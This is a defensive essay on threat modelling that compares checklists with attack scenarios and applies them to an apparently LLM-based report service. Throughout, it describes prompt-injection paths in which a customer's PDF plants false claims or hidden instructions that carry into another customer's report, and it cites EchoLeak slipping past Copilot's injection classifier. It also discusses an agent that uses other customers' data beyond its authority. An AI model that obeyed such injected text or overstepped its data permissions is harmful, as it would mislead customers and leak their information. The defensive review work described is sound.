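Experiments on methods closer to attack scenarios have mostly compared those methods with each other. Opdahl and Sindre (2009), who had proposed misuse cases, tested them against attack trees with 63 students. According to Scandariato and colleagues, the students tended to identify more threats with attack trees but preferred neither technique. The result is more credible because it favoured the alternative to the researchers' own technique. However, Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant, so the result concerns only the number of threats identified.

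The same two researchers helped repeat the experiment with practitioners in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014). Participants again found more threats with attack trees, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024). *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites this line of work as showing that attack trees "allowed for better analysis". That claim is too strong, because the evidence is one unchecked count and one difference that could be due to chance.

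The form of the two techniques may also affect how many threats get counted. An attack tree with twelve leaves has twelve things to count, while a misuse case with five steps may count as a single threat, so the analyst who drew the tree hasn't necessarily thought of more attacks.

A smaller experiment tested a technique closer to an attack path. Misuse case maps relate misuse cases to the system's architecture. Scandariato and colleagues report that Karpati and two co-authors compared these maps with ordinary misuse cases and architecture diagrams in an experiment with 33 students. The maps didn't increase the number of threats students identified, and students found them harder to learn. But students using the maps identified significantly more mitigations. This fits what one would expect, because someone who can see which components an attack passes through can think of more places to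 stop it.

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University made a broader comparison in the 2016 fiscal year. It covered Ford's "lightweight" version of STRIDE, the Security Cards and Persona non Grata, which starts from an unwelcome user. *Hybrid Thread Modeling Method* (Mead, Shull and colleagues, 2020) names the two test cases as aircraft maintenance and a swarm of drones.

Each method had a different weakness. Teams using STRIDE reported few false positives, but their results were inconsistent and seemed to depend on who was in the team. Teams using the Security Cards found almost every type of threat but also reported many false positives. Teams using Persona non Grata reported fewer false positives and agreed more with each other, but found only some types of threat.

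The last result is expected for a method that starts from a particular attacker. The STRIDE result is more surprising, because a framework is supposed to make reviews repeatable. Reviewers' answers probably still depend on whether anyone in the room knows, for example, how a data store fails. The Security Cards don't represent checklists or scenarios very well, since they prescribe neither a component to check nor a sequence of steps.

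### Why 27 threats can be fewer than 13

The most informative comparison for a working reviewer is *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), though it involved only seven people. Two teams of industrial experts analyzed the same automotive system, a mobile app that drivers and technicians use to update the software in a vehicle's control units. After a training day, each team had two three-hour sessions.

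One team, with three members, used STRIDE per element and set priorities at the end. The other, with four members including a trainee, used a variant called eSTRIDE. It first marked on the diagram the important assets, what needed protecting about each, and which protections the system already had. It then followed the high-priority assets through the system from end to end, looking only for threats to them.

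Which method does better depends on what you count. The figures in the table are from Tuma and colleagues, except for the last row, which is calculated from the others.

| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team |
|---|---|---|
| Documented threats | 27 | 13 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| High-priority correct threats | 4 | 8 |
| Threats with too little information to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |
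| Precision, leaving out unclear threats | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision, counting unclear threats as wrong | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The 15 unclear threats had plausible locations on the diagram and fitted the team's assumptions, but the team had described neither a realistic attack nor a vulnerability. One entry read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." For one threat to the same app, the eSTRIDE team described which data an attacker would collect and what the attacker could then reach.

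The researchers checked what the eSTRIDE team had done with those 15. For eight of them, the team had worked out a possible attack and found it infeasible. It had skipped six because its rules excluded them, and had described the remaining one properly as a high-priority threat. So at least one entry that looked like padding referred to a serious threat, and a reader of the STRIDE team's report could not have told which.

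The number of threats also depends on how reviewers count repeats. If somebody can eavesdrop on ten data flows, a reviewer may record one threat or ten. In the newspaper study, the teams' diagrams contained an average of 214 possible threats when the researchers counted each one at every element, but about 60 when they counted each kind once. Counting repeats makes a method look more productive if it encourages people to repeat themselves. A raw total also counts a nuisance the same as a threat that could stop a vehicle.

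These results don't show that eSTRIDE is better in general. Only one team used each method, so the result could reflect the people rather than the method, and the researchers suggest that team dynamics may explain some differences in how the teams worked. The eSTRIDE team also missed six medium- and low-priority threats that the STRIDE team found, and the STRIDE team finished about an hour early.

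Of these experiments, the one by Tuma and colleagues comes closest to comparing a checklist with attack scenarios, because one team went through the diagram by type of element and the other followed what mattered across several elements. It isn't a direct comparison, since both teams used the STRIDE categories and both were supposed to develop attacks. The researchers transcribed nine hours of discussion and found that in both teams, high-priority threats tended to come up near passages in which people were developing an attack scenario or identifying a vulnerability. This gives some support to using scenarios, but the scoring made the result likely, because a threat counted as correct only if the team had described an attack scenario or a vulnerability.

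### When a scenario is a way of reading

People who argue for scenarios sometimes cite a much older experiment. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) asked 48 graduate students, working in teams of three, to find faults in descriptions of what a program should do. Some teams had no particular method, some had a checklist and some had "scenarios". The scenario teams found about 35 percent more faults than the others, and the checklist teams did no better than those with no method.

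In that experiment, a scenario was a reading task for finding one class of fault, with instructions to follow and questions to answer along the way. For example, one reader might list the data items in the document and check that all mentions of each item were consistent. The researchers made the scenarios by turning checklist items into procedures, and gave each member of a team a different one. The scenarios had nothing to do with attackers, so the result can't show that imagining an attacker finds more than checking a list.

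Later experiments gave mixed evidence for even this result. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, found no evidence that scenarios helped. Porter and Votta (1998) ran a replication with professional developers, and the results again favoured scenarios.

The inspection experiments give some reason to expect that a security checklist will work better if its items are procedures rather than yes-or-no questions. A reviewer can easily answer yes to "Does the application filter links in the model's output?" without testing the filter. With a procedure, the reviewer would write down every form of link that the screen can display and try each one against the filter. Nobody has tested whether procedures work better on this kind of problem.

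### What a list adds to being asked

Reviewers who use a checklist may find more problems partly because they have been told to look for them. *Less Is More* (Braz et al., 2022) separated the effect of this instruction from that of the checklist in an online code review experiment with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Reviewers explicitly asked to focus on security were about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when its items matched the vulnerabilities in the code.

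A checklist may add more to a review of a system with 46 elements than to a review of a short piece of code, which is easier to keep in one's head. But the experiment is a reason to be careful with comparisons of the form "we introduced a checklist and found more problems", because the announcement that came with the checklist may have caused most of the increase.

A study of software engineering students suggests that a single question can also direct attention to how components affect each other. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling Competency*, scored the security analyses of 15 student teams at Purdue University, five from each of three semesters. The teams had built a copy of a registry of downloadable software packages. Students in all three semesters learned STRIDE, but only those in the last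 also had a lecture on systems thinking, which covers the relations between parts and the perspectives of different people.

On a scale from 0 to 3, the last group averaged 2.55 for systems thinking, while the others averaged 1.65 and 1.45. The gap was widest for relationships between components, where the last group scored 2.8 and both earlier groups scored 1.4. The groups' STRIDE scores were much closer, so a team could apply the framework competently and still say little about interactions.

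Joshi and colleagues did not assign students to the groups at random, and the last group also used a new modelling tool. More importantly, that group had to answer two questions that weren't on the earlier report forms: whether any risk in the system came from several components interacting, and whether the team had noticed it during the STRIDE analysis or "only just now". So the higher scores can't be attributed to the lecture alone. This hardly weakens the finding for a practical reviewer, because adding two questions to a form takes less work than teaching a course. However, the scores measure how well the students discussed interactions, and nobody checked whether the attacks they described would work.

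Lists seem to help most when the reviewer isn't a security specialist. De Gramatica and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment*, studied professionals in air traffic management. Non-experts with a catalogue identified threats and controls of about the same quality as security experts without one. Non-experts worried about finding their way through the catalogue, especially if it was long and general, while experts valued it as a shared vocabulary and a final check for anything they had missed.

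### What carries over to AI systems

People reviewing AI systems probably also overlook most of a long list, because this tendency depends more on people's attention than on the technology. If anything, it should be worse for a system with a language model, because the reviewer has to answer OWASP's questions as well as all the ordinary ones. The finding about vague entries should also apply to AI systems, since "the model can be manipulated" is as easy to write as "the phone can be hacked".

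The numbers don't transfer to AI systems. A recall of 0.36 depends on a particular catalogue, and the catalogues for AI systems are newer and still changing. Researchers can judge many threats to an ordinary system from its design. For example, if a database accepts connections without a password, the threat is real. But whether an instruction hidden in a PDF will steer P1 depends on the model, the prompt and the attempt, so a reference list based on the design would contain guesses. The study of the report service by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues avoided this problem only by scoring each method against another list.

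Most of the participants were students, which matters less for ordinary systems than it might seem. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* tested diagrams that place an unwanted event between its causes and its consequences, and found that graduate students as a group performed similarly to security experts. But the case was familiar and well defined, so the finding may not apply to AI agents, which are still unfamiliar to many experienced security engineers.

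Those engineers are in the same position as de Gramatica's non-experts, so a good AI checklist could help them more than the experiments on ordinary software suggest. It could also help them less. A catalogue helped in air traffic management because people had already worked out which threats belonged in it, and that work is at an earlier stage for agents. Existing experiments don't show which outcome is more likely.

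EchoLeak and the payment protocol show that attacks can depend on combinations of steps. However, none of the experiments shows that people who trace attack scenarios through a system find more of these combinations than people who spend the same amount of time using a checklist.

### A trial that would compare them directly

Researchers already have most of the techniques for such a trial. In *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, Tuma and Mbaka (2022) planned an experiment on how people's backgrounds affect their results, with random groups, a shared data flow diagram and a reference analysis prepared in advance. Sharing one diagram prevents results from differing because some participants' diagrams leave out a component. They also planned for participants to work individually, which yields a larger number of independent results than putting the same people into teams.

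The system under review should be real enough to attack. Two small agents would be better than one, say a mail assistant and a service that writes reports, so that the result doesn't depend on a single design. The researchers would build in three kinds of problem:

- faults in a single component, such as a database that any account can open
- chains of two or more weaknesses
- excessive permissions that let the agent do harm without an attacker

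They would also need decoys, because otherwise a participant who suspects everything would score well. In Mbaka and Tuma's 2024 design, which they piloted with 41 master's students, participants judge a prepared list of threats, half of them bogus. In one of the bogus threats, an attacker submits code to a repository whose protection rules would prevent it. An AI version might include an attack that looks plausible on the diagram but fails because ordinary code checks the recipient of every message.

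Whoever plants the problems can easily decide the outcome, because problems taken from OWASP's list will favour the checklist group and problems taken from published attack chains will favour the scenario group. Two people could plant them independently, one working from incident reports and the other from the agent's design, without seeing the material that participants will use. Because models respond inconsistently, the researchers would decide in advance how often a planted attack must succeed to count as real, then run each one repeatedly.

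Participants would fall into four random groups, with the same documents, training time and working hours:

| Group | Instructions | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Look for security problems | How much comes from being asked |
| Checklist | STRIDE for each element, then OWASP's list for agents | Whether a list adds to being asked |
| Scenarios | Choose attackers and harms, and trace each attack step by step | Whether tracing finds different problems from the list |
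| Both | Half the time on each | Whether a mixture beats either method in the same total time |

The first group matters because of the result on code review. If both methods had only beaten a group that nobody had asked to think about security, the trial would have measured the effect of asking people to think about it.

It is hard to design a report form that doesn't favour one group. A form with a column for each step of an attack would push the checklist group into writing scenarios, and a form organised by component would put the scenario group at a disadvantage. A neutral form could have fields for what goes wrong, where, and what in the design allows it. People who don't know which group wrote an entry would then match it to the underlying problem, so that ten entries about one fault count once. They would also test any plausible attack that doesn't rely on a planted problem, because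 participants may find problems that the researchers missed.

The main result should be recall, reported separately for single faults, chains and excessive permissions, because a combined figure could hide the difference the trial is meant to find. Precision and productivity would show how many false reports and how much time came with the extra findings. The researchers should set the severity of each planted problem before they see any reports. All groups should have the same access to language models, or none. Otherwise, the trial may compare the participants' software rather than the methods.

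By the rule of thumb given earlier, each group needs about 16σ²/δ² people to detect a difference of δ between two groups, where σ is the standard deviation. In the newspaper study, the standard deviation of recall was 0.25, so detecting a difference of 0.15 would take about 44 people per group. Without the one exceptional team, the standard deviation falls to about 0.14, and about 15 people per group would be enough. A study with four groups would therefore need about 60 to 180 reviewers, and possibly more, since individuals may vary more than teams do.

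If the researchers can't find that many specialists, they could drop the mixed group and recruit fewer people, or use students and accept that the answer applies only to beginners. They should also decide in advance how small a difference in recall must be for the methods to count as equivalent in practice. Otherwise, if the trial finds no significant difference, reviewers won't be able to say whether the choice of method matters, as happened with the comparison of the two STRIDE variants.

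## Combining the two in one review

A team reviewing a system can use both a checklist and attack scenarios, but it has to decide which to use first. Nobody seems to have tested whether the order changes what a team finds, so the reasons for choosing an order are practical.

### Three orders of work

Starting with the checklist lets the team find ordinary faults before it writes scenarios. If any account can open the report service's customer database, the team should learn this in the first hour. Otherwise, many of its scenarios will end at that same database. A checklist also gives beginners a place to start. In de Gramatica's air traffic study, non-experts with a catalogue did about as well as experts without one.

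This order can go wrong if the team writes scenarios only about the checklist lines it couldn't tick. It would then miss the scenario about the mail assistant, because the reviewer correctly ticked the calendar permission. The scenarios should cover harms that nobody has traced yet, and they should be able to pass through any component, ticked or not.

Starting with scenarios keeps the checklist from narrowing what the team thinks of. Someone who has just spent a morning on OWASP's ten categories will probably write ten scenarios, one per category. Experts lose little by saving the checklist for a final check. Beginners are likely to do badly if they start with scenarios, because they may not know that text can steer a model.

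The third possibility is to have one team use the list while another writes scenarios, working from the same diagram and not discussing their results until both have finished. The overlap between their results then roughly indicates how many threats both missed. But this takes about twice as many people, and the results are hard to merge because the teams may describe the same problem differently. The list team may have written "tampering, customer records" where the scenario team wrote "A's claim ends up in B's report". Two findings can share an entry if one fix would remove both problems.

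| Situation | Suggested order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | List first | They need to learn what can go wrong |
| Experts | Scenarios first | They know the common faults and can use the list to catch omissions |
| New design | Scenarios on a rough diagram, then the list once the design settles | The architecture is still cheap to change, and there are few settings to check |
| New design that could do serious harm | Separate teams | A missed problem would cost more than the extra people |
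| Small change | List for the changed parts, then any old scenarios that the change affects | Most earlier answers still hold |

The old scenarios matter even when a change to the system looks small. Suppose the company lets P3, which writes the reports, search the web. The list produces a few questions about P3 and the new flows. But in the pump maker's scenario, it took four steps to get a false claim in front of P3, and now anyone who can publish a web page may be able to do it in one.

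### EBIOS Risk Manager

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, publishes a method that starts with a list and then builds scenarios. The English edition, *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019), divides the work into five workshops. The last column of the table applies them to the report service.

| Workshop | Length | Main participants | Result | On the report service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and security baseline | 1–3 half-days | Management, business staff, head of security, IT | What needs protecting, which events the organisation fears, and where it falls short of the rules that apply to it | Feared event: customer B gets a report containing a false claim |
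| 2. Risk origins | 2 hours to 1 day | Management, business staff, head of security | Three to six pairs, each made up of an attacker and an aim | A pump maker who wants a rival to lose sales |
| 3. Strategic scenarios | 1–3 half-days | Business staff, architects, head of security | Broad routes to the aim, often through partners or suppliers, with a severity | The pump maker uses its position as a customer |
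| 4. Operational scenarios | 1–3 half-days | Head of security, IT | The technical steps of each route, with a likelihood | The five steps from PDF to report |
| 5. Risk treatment | 2–4 half-days | As in workshop 1 | New controls, who is responsible for them, and the risk that remains | A label on each saved field showing its source |

The meetings add up to between just under three days and seven and a half, without preparation or writing up.

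The baseline is the checklist part of the review. The team lists every relevant standard, regulation and set of good practices, marks each as applied, applied with restrictions or not applied, and explains the gaps. ANSSI's running example is an invented vaccine maker. Its administrator account doesn't identify who is using it, because the business software doesn't support accounts that do, and a working group is still writing the company's backup policy. For an AI system, the team could add OWASP's lists to the baseline.

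These gaps go into the later workshops, where the team looks at what an attacker could do with them. The scenarios also test measures already in place, so a tick in workshop 1 doesn't exempt a component from workshop 4. ANSSI's reason, which the record-number example also illustrated, is that an attack may exploit several weaknesses that look insignificant one at a time.

Workshop 2 deliberately narrows the field, since a team can't follow every attacker. To show what this leaves out, ANSSI suggests a matrix that sets the feared events from workshop 1 against the finished scenarios. The vaccine company lists seven feared events and ends up with five scenarios. Comparing the two gives this result:

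| Feared event | Severity (out of 4) | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or destruction of research data | 3 | None |
| Altered research data, leading to a wrong vaccine formula | 3 | None |
| Leak of research data | 3 | Three |
| Vaccine tests stop for more than a week | 2 | None |
| Leak of manufacturing know-how | 2 | None |
| Production or distribution stops for more than a week at the peak of an epidemic | 4 | Two |
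| Altered quality-control results | 4 | None |

Five of the seven have no scenario, including one with the highest severity. The company set aside the threat of a terrorist altering the vaccines as not very relevant, though its management decided to monitor it. Someone could also alter quality-control results for a more ordinary reason, such as hiding a bad batch. The matrix can help the team notice this and either go back to workshop 2 or record why it won't.

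The method's split between baseline and scenarios causes a problem with agents. The current French edition, ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2024), assigns the most common risks, including accidents, to the baseline and reserves scenarios for intentional attacks. An agent that oversteps its authority without an attacker would therefore fall under the baseline. But few baseline rules would prompt a reviewer to ask whether P3 might fill a gap in one customer's report with another customer's figures. A team reviewing an agent should add the agent itself to the attackers in workshop 2, even though this departs from ANSSI's rule.

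ANSSI has also written about AI directly, in *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), issued with international partners. The document aims to give a broad overview of cyber risks rather than an exhaustive list of vulnerabilities, and it considers whole systems as well as their AI components. According to Digital Watch's *France’s ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems*, the risks include supply chain attacks, the connections between AI and other IT systems, and a long-term loss of control over processes that AI runs. A team could use these risks as prompts in the first two workshops. They don't replace a worked example, because they concern AI systems in general and a scenario needs a particular system.

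### What-If/Checklist and ISO/IEC 27005

Chemical plant safety engineers also combine the two methods, but usually in the opposite order. In What-If/Checklist analysis, a team takes one part of a plant at a time and asks questions such as "What if the cooling pump stops?" For each question, it records the consequences, the existing safeguards and any recommendation. It then goes through a checklist to find what the questions missed. The US workplace safety regulator accepts this method for the hazard analysis it requires of plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals.

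The same approach works on a data flow diagram. For P4, which prepares customer records, the team might ask, "What if a record contains text that a customer wrote?" or "What if two customers have the same name?" Each question is less than a full attack scenario because it starts from one event and may leave out how that event came about. A team can therefore ask twenty such questions in the time it takes to trace one attacker, then trace only the ones with worrying answers.

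The international standard ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), describes an event-based and an asset-based approach to identifying information security risks. Readers can easily mistake these approaches for scenarios and checklists. According to the training and certification body PECB, the event-based approach works at a high level, starting from the sources of risk and their effects on interested parties, while the asset-based approach works in more detail, starting from particular assets, threats and vulnerabilities.

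Both approaches lead to scenarios. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024*, the Australian and New Zealand adoption, puts strategic scenarios under the event-based approach and operational scenarios under the asset-based one. EBIOS uses the same terms, and ANSSI describes the 2024 edition of EBIOS as conforming to the ISO standard.

The British standard BS 7799-3 treats asset-based and scenario-based assessment as fundamentally identical, according to O'Reilly's *Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*, a chapter from a book on risk management. The reasoning is that an event consists of a threat exploiting a vulnerability, and its consequence is what happens to the asset, so both methods record the same facts. This is convincing for a single event but less so for a chain of events, because a table of assets, threats and vulnerabilities can contain every step of the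 $80 camera purchase without showing that one step makes the next possible.

ISO/IEC 27005 uses a checklist near the end. The organisation determines which controls it needs to treat its risks, then compares them with the controls in Annex A of a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27001. The website ISO27001security describes that annex as an incomplete set of possible controls, to be checked for relevance to the risks already identified. The checklist at the start of EBIOS shows an attacker's opportunities, while the comparison at the end of ISO/IEC 27005 can reveal a control that everyone forgot. A team can do both, and the second pass should be quick if it uses the same list.

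### Passing findings in both directions

Whichever comes first, the team should use the list and the scenarios to correct each other. To do this, it tags each step of a scenario with the matching framework entry, or marks it as having no match. The table shows the tags for the pump maker's scenario, using OWASP's 2026 categories for language model applications. Another reviewer might choose some tags differently.

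| Step | Matching category | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A e-mails a PDF with the false claim | Prompt injection, if the PDF contains instructions. None, if it contains only a false statement | Nothing further, because customers are supposed to send PDFs |
| 2. P1 repeats the claim in its own description | None | Proposes a new entry |
| 3. The workflow saves the description | Data and model poisoning | Checks the saved fields |
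| 4. P4 puts the claim into the records for B | None | Proposes a new entry |
| 5. P3 writes the claim into B's report | Misinformation | Checks who reads reports before delivery |

A step without a tag may or may not belong on the list. Sending a PDF is normal use, like pressing "approve" in the payment attack, so an entry such as "customers can send files" wouldn't help anyone. Step 2 is more promising, and its general form might be, "Does any process rewrite outside text so that a later reader can't tell who wrote it?" Step 4 could become, "Does any process combine material from different customers?"

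Before adding an entry to the checklist, the team should check whether it applies to a second system. The question from step 2, for example, also applies to the mail assistant, whose summaries restate strangers' claims in the assistant's own words. An entry that applies only to the system it came from belongs in that system's notes. Without a rule like this, the checklist will keep growing until it is open to the same complaints about length that Shostack's firm makes.

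The exchange in the other direction starts from list entries that no scenario has used. Here, seven of OWASP's ten categories have no matching step. For each, the team either writes a scenario or gives a reason for not writing one:

- **Sensitive information disclosure:** write a scenario in which one customer gets another's sales figures.
- **Excessive agency:** write a scenario in which P3 borrows another customer's data with no attacker involved.
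- **Supply chain:** ask the supplier who can change the model, and write a scenario if the answer is vague.
- **Unbounded consumption:** send an enormous PDF and see what happens. A one-step attack doesn't need a scenario.
- **Hidden context exposure:** read the prompts. If they contain no secrets and enforce no permissions, say so, with the date.
- **Vector and embedding weaknesses:** give a reason. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found this category not applicable to the service, but somebody should look again if the company adds a search index.
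- **Improper output handling:** write a scenario in which text from a PDF reaches a dashboard that displays it as code.

Marking a checklist item "not applicable" requires a reason. A good reason mentions a fact that could change, so that a later reviewer can tell whether that fact still holds.

Teams can easily leave the edition of the list and the component out of the tags. The edition is needed because OWASP renumbers its categories. The component is needed because a scenario tagged "prompt injection at P1" does not cover the fields that customers fill in when they register, and a team that counts the whole category as covered will overlook them.

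### Scenarios in the rules for frontier models

The companies that build the most capable models also have to combine lists with scenarios, but for much larger harms. Many publish a safety framework, a company policy on how to find and limit catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent overall and 16 percent for identifying risks.

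The risk identification criteria call for a list of known risks sorted into categories, an open-ended search for unknown ones, and scenarios that model how a risk turns into harm. Stelling and colleagues found that the policies tend to concentrate on predefined categories, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A developer that works this way will write scenarios only about dangers it has already named.

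The scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Campos, whose earlier work supplied the benchmark, also helped apply it, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with his view of good risk management. The policies also change. Anthropic, which scored highest at 34 percent, rewrote its policy in February 2026.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about scenarios. Developers can sign it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, specifies four risks that signatories must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and develop scenarios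 for each risk they identify. This follows the list-first order but adds an open search, which most of the twelve policies lacked, before the scenarios.

Legal enforcement could make scenarios worse as well as better. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a developer broke a specific commitment than a vague one, so its lawyers may prefer scenarios that are too vague to test.

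The report service also can't rely on the scenarios that the Code requires, because they concern large-scale harm from a model, whereas the pump maker's attack depends on how one company stores its customers' records.

### A one-day review: the author's proposal

The plan below is the author's untested proposal for a system about the size of the report service. It combines separate work with the two-way exchange and needs four people: a lead reviewer, a developer who built the service, a security engineer who didn't, and someone who deals with customers. The developer spends two hours beforehand drawing the diagram and listing what enters each prompt.

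| Time | People | Work | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:45 | All four | Correct the diagram and agree on the worst outcomes | A diagram and up to five specific harms |
| 9:45–11:45 | Developer and security engineer | Apply OWASP's ten categories to the four model processes | 40 answers, with the evidence for each |
| 9:45–11:45 | Lead and customer specialist, in another room | Write three scenarios, 40 minutes each | Three tables of steps, with assumptions marked |
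| 11:45–12:30 | All four | Tag the steps and merge duplicates | One list of problems, plus untagged steps and unused entries |
| 13:30–14:30 | All four | Deal with unused entries, and with harms that have no scenario | New scenarios, or reasons for not writing them |
| 14:30–16:00 | Developer and security engineer | Check assumptions by reading queries, settings and real data | Assumptions confirmed, disproved or still open |
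| 14:30–16:00 | Lead and customer specialist | Write up the scenarios and propose new list entries | Scenarios that an outsider could test |
| 16:00–17:00 | All four | Decide what to fix, test or accept | A name and a date for every open item |

This takes 28 working hours, or 30 with the diagram. The pair working through the checklist has three minutes per question, which is enough to look at a setting but not to test a filter. The 166 STRIDE questions would take more than eight hours at the same pace, so the ordinary software needs a separate review. If that review hasn't been done, it should come first, because an attacker who can log in to the database doesn't need a PDF to attack the system.

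A team of four beginners should spend the first hour after the opening meeting going through the checklist together, then write two scenarios instead of three. Two people can probably review a small change in a morning if someone kept the old scenarios.

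## Testing the architecture and its controls against scenarios

By the end of a one-day review, a team has several scenarios and a list of controls that ought to stop them, but it has not yet tested those controls by attacking the system. Some controls may exist only in a design document, and others may work well only against attacks that differ from the ones in the scenarios. The team can find these problems by making a table that matches the controls to the steps of each scenario, then testing the most important combinations.

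### A table of steps and controls

The table has a row for each step and a column for each control. Each cell gets one of four marks:

- *absent*: nobody has built the control, or it doesn't operate at this step
- *claimed*: a document or a developer says that it does
- *present*: the reviewer has seen it in the code, the settings or the daily work
- *shown to work*: somebody attempted this step and the control stopped it

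A dash means that the control couldn't stop the step even if it worked perfectly. The example below uses the pump maker's attack again, in which customer A's PDF puts a false claim into customer B's report. It is set a few weeks after the first review of the report service. By then, the company has bought a filter that looks for hidden instructions in attachments and has begun to label saved text with its source.

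| Step | Attachment filter | Fixed fields | Source labels | One-customer query | Authorisation check | Analyst's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. A sends a PDF with a hidden instruction | Shown to work | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1b. A sends a PDF with only a false statement | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2. P1 repeats the claim in its description | – | Absent | – | – | – | – |
| 3. The workflow saves the description | – | – | Present | – | – | – |
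| 4. P4 puts the claim into B's material | – | – | Absent | Claimed | – | – |
| 5. P3 writes the claim into B's report | – | – | – | – | – | Present |

Each mark describes a control at a particular step. The filter passed its test against hidden instructions but gets a dash in the next row because that row has no hidden instructions to find. The authorisation check has only dashes because B is entitled to B's report.

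Source labels take up two rows because the workflow has to write the label at step 3 and P4 has to act on it at step 4, for example by leaving out text that another customer wrote. The company has built only the step 3 part. A status report that listed source labels as present would be accurate but would not show that the step 4 part is missing.

The team can use the other marks to decide what to do next. Somebody can settle the claimed query in ten minutes by reading it. The analyst's check will take longer to settle, because an employee reads the reports but nobody knows whether she would notice a false statement about a pump.

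### Complete element coverage with no path coverage

The attack passes through five components: the e-mail intake, P1, the store, P4 and P3. The team has looked at all five, so its element coverage is 100 percent. Path coverage is the share of identified attack paths for which somebody has shown a working control. The table contains two paths, starting at 1a and 1b, and only the first has such a control, so path coverage is 50 percent.

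Before the company bought the filter, path coverage was zero. Element coverage could have been complete even then, with a successful test at every component:

| Component | Control that passed its test | Why the pump maker's attack still works |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail intake | Rejects duplicate messages | A sends the PDF once |
| P1 | Can't connect to the internet | P1 only has to describe the PDF |
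| Store | Requires a login | The workflow has one |
| P4 | Can't change the records it reads | P4 only has to read them |
| P3 | Releases a report only to its customer | B is that customer |

An auditor who saw only the first two columns would have good reason to be pleased.

Path coverage can mislead because the team decides which paths to count. A team that finds one path, blocks it and stops looking reports 100 percent coverage. A team can also raise the figure by splitting an easily blocked path into several. The figure is useful only when reported with the list of paths, and only for comparing the same list before and after a change.

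### What "covering" a technique means in practice

Companies that sell security software have had this problem for years with MITRE's ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques against ordinary computer systems that ATLAS is modelled on. Many products label each of their detection rules with an ATT&CK technique, and customers and consultants then count how many techniques a product covers. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) tested whether this count is a good measure of security. They found that products covering the same technique do not reliably cover the same real threats.

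Virkud and colleagues examined the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. ATT&CK then had 191 techniques, and each product had at least one rule for 48 to 55 percent of them. When they removed the rules that the vendors rated low or medium in risk, which busy analysts are less likely to follow up, coverage fell to 25 or 26 percent.

A technique counts as covered even if a product has only one rule for it. Carbon Black had 142 rules for running malicious code through a trusted program, while roughly a tenth of all techniques had just one rule in any given product. One of Carbon Black's rules for the technique of removing traces triggers when a particular Windows program clears the logs. An attacker who deletes the log files some other way uses the same technique without triggering that rule.

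The labels also varied between vendors. The researchers found 37 specific threats, such as a named piece of malware, covered by at least two of the rule sets. The vendors often labelled the same behaviour as different techniques, and each choice was defensible. Two vendors could therefore detect the same attack but claim to cover different parts of the catalogue.

Full coverage isn't a realistic goal either. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, sometimes for good reason. Some techniques take place where software on a company's computers can't detect them, such as on social media, and others look so much like normal work that a rule would constantly raise false alarms.

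*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024), an analysis of MITRE's own product tests, found that products detected the same technique far more reliably in some evaluations than in others. It attributes this to attackers using completely different procedures to carry out one technique, which makes a technique too coarse a unit for measuring detection. Newer rules still appear to leave gaps in detection. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) describes detection rules as covering only a fraction of the techniques.

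All of this evidence concerns ordinary software, but the same reasoning applies to AI systems. "Prompt injection" is at least as broad a category as "removing traces". Microsoft's Copilot had a classifier for prompt injection, so a coverage chart would have marked that category as covered, but the EchoLeak e-mail still got through. In a control table, a detection rule counts as shown to work only after someone has carried out the attack step and an alert has reached a person.

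### Finding the smallest set of controls

A team usually has several paths to the same harm and can't afford to fix everything. A *cut set* is a set of controls that together stop every identified path. To find one, the reviewer lists the controls that would stop each path and then chooses at least one from every list. Suppose the team has identified four ways for a false claim to reach B's report:

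| Path | Controls that would stop it |
|---|---|
| A's PDF → P1 → store → P4 → P3 | Fixed fields at P1, one-customer query, analyst's check |
| A's e-mail text → P2 → store → P4 → P3 | Fixed fields at P2, one-customer query, analyst's check |
| A's registration form → store → P4 → P3 | Limits on the form, one-customer query, analyst's check |
| Stolen staff login → finished report | Second factor at login |

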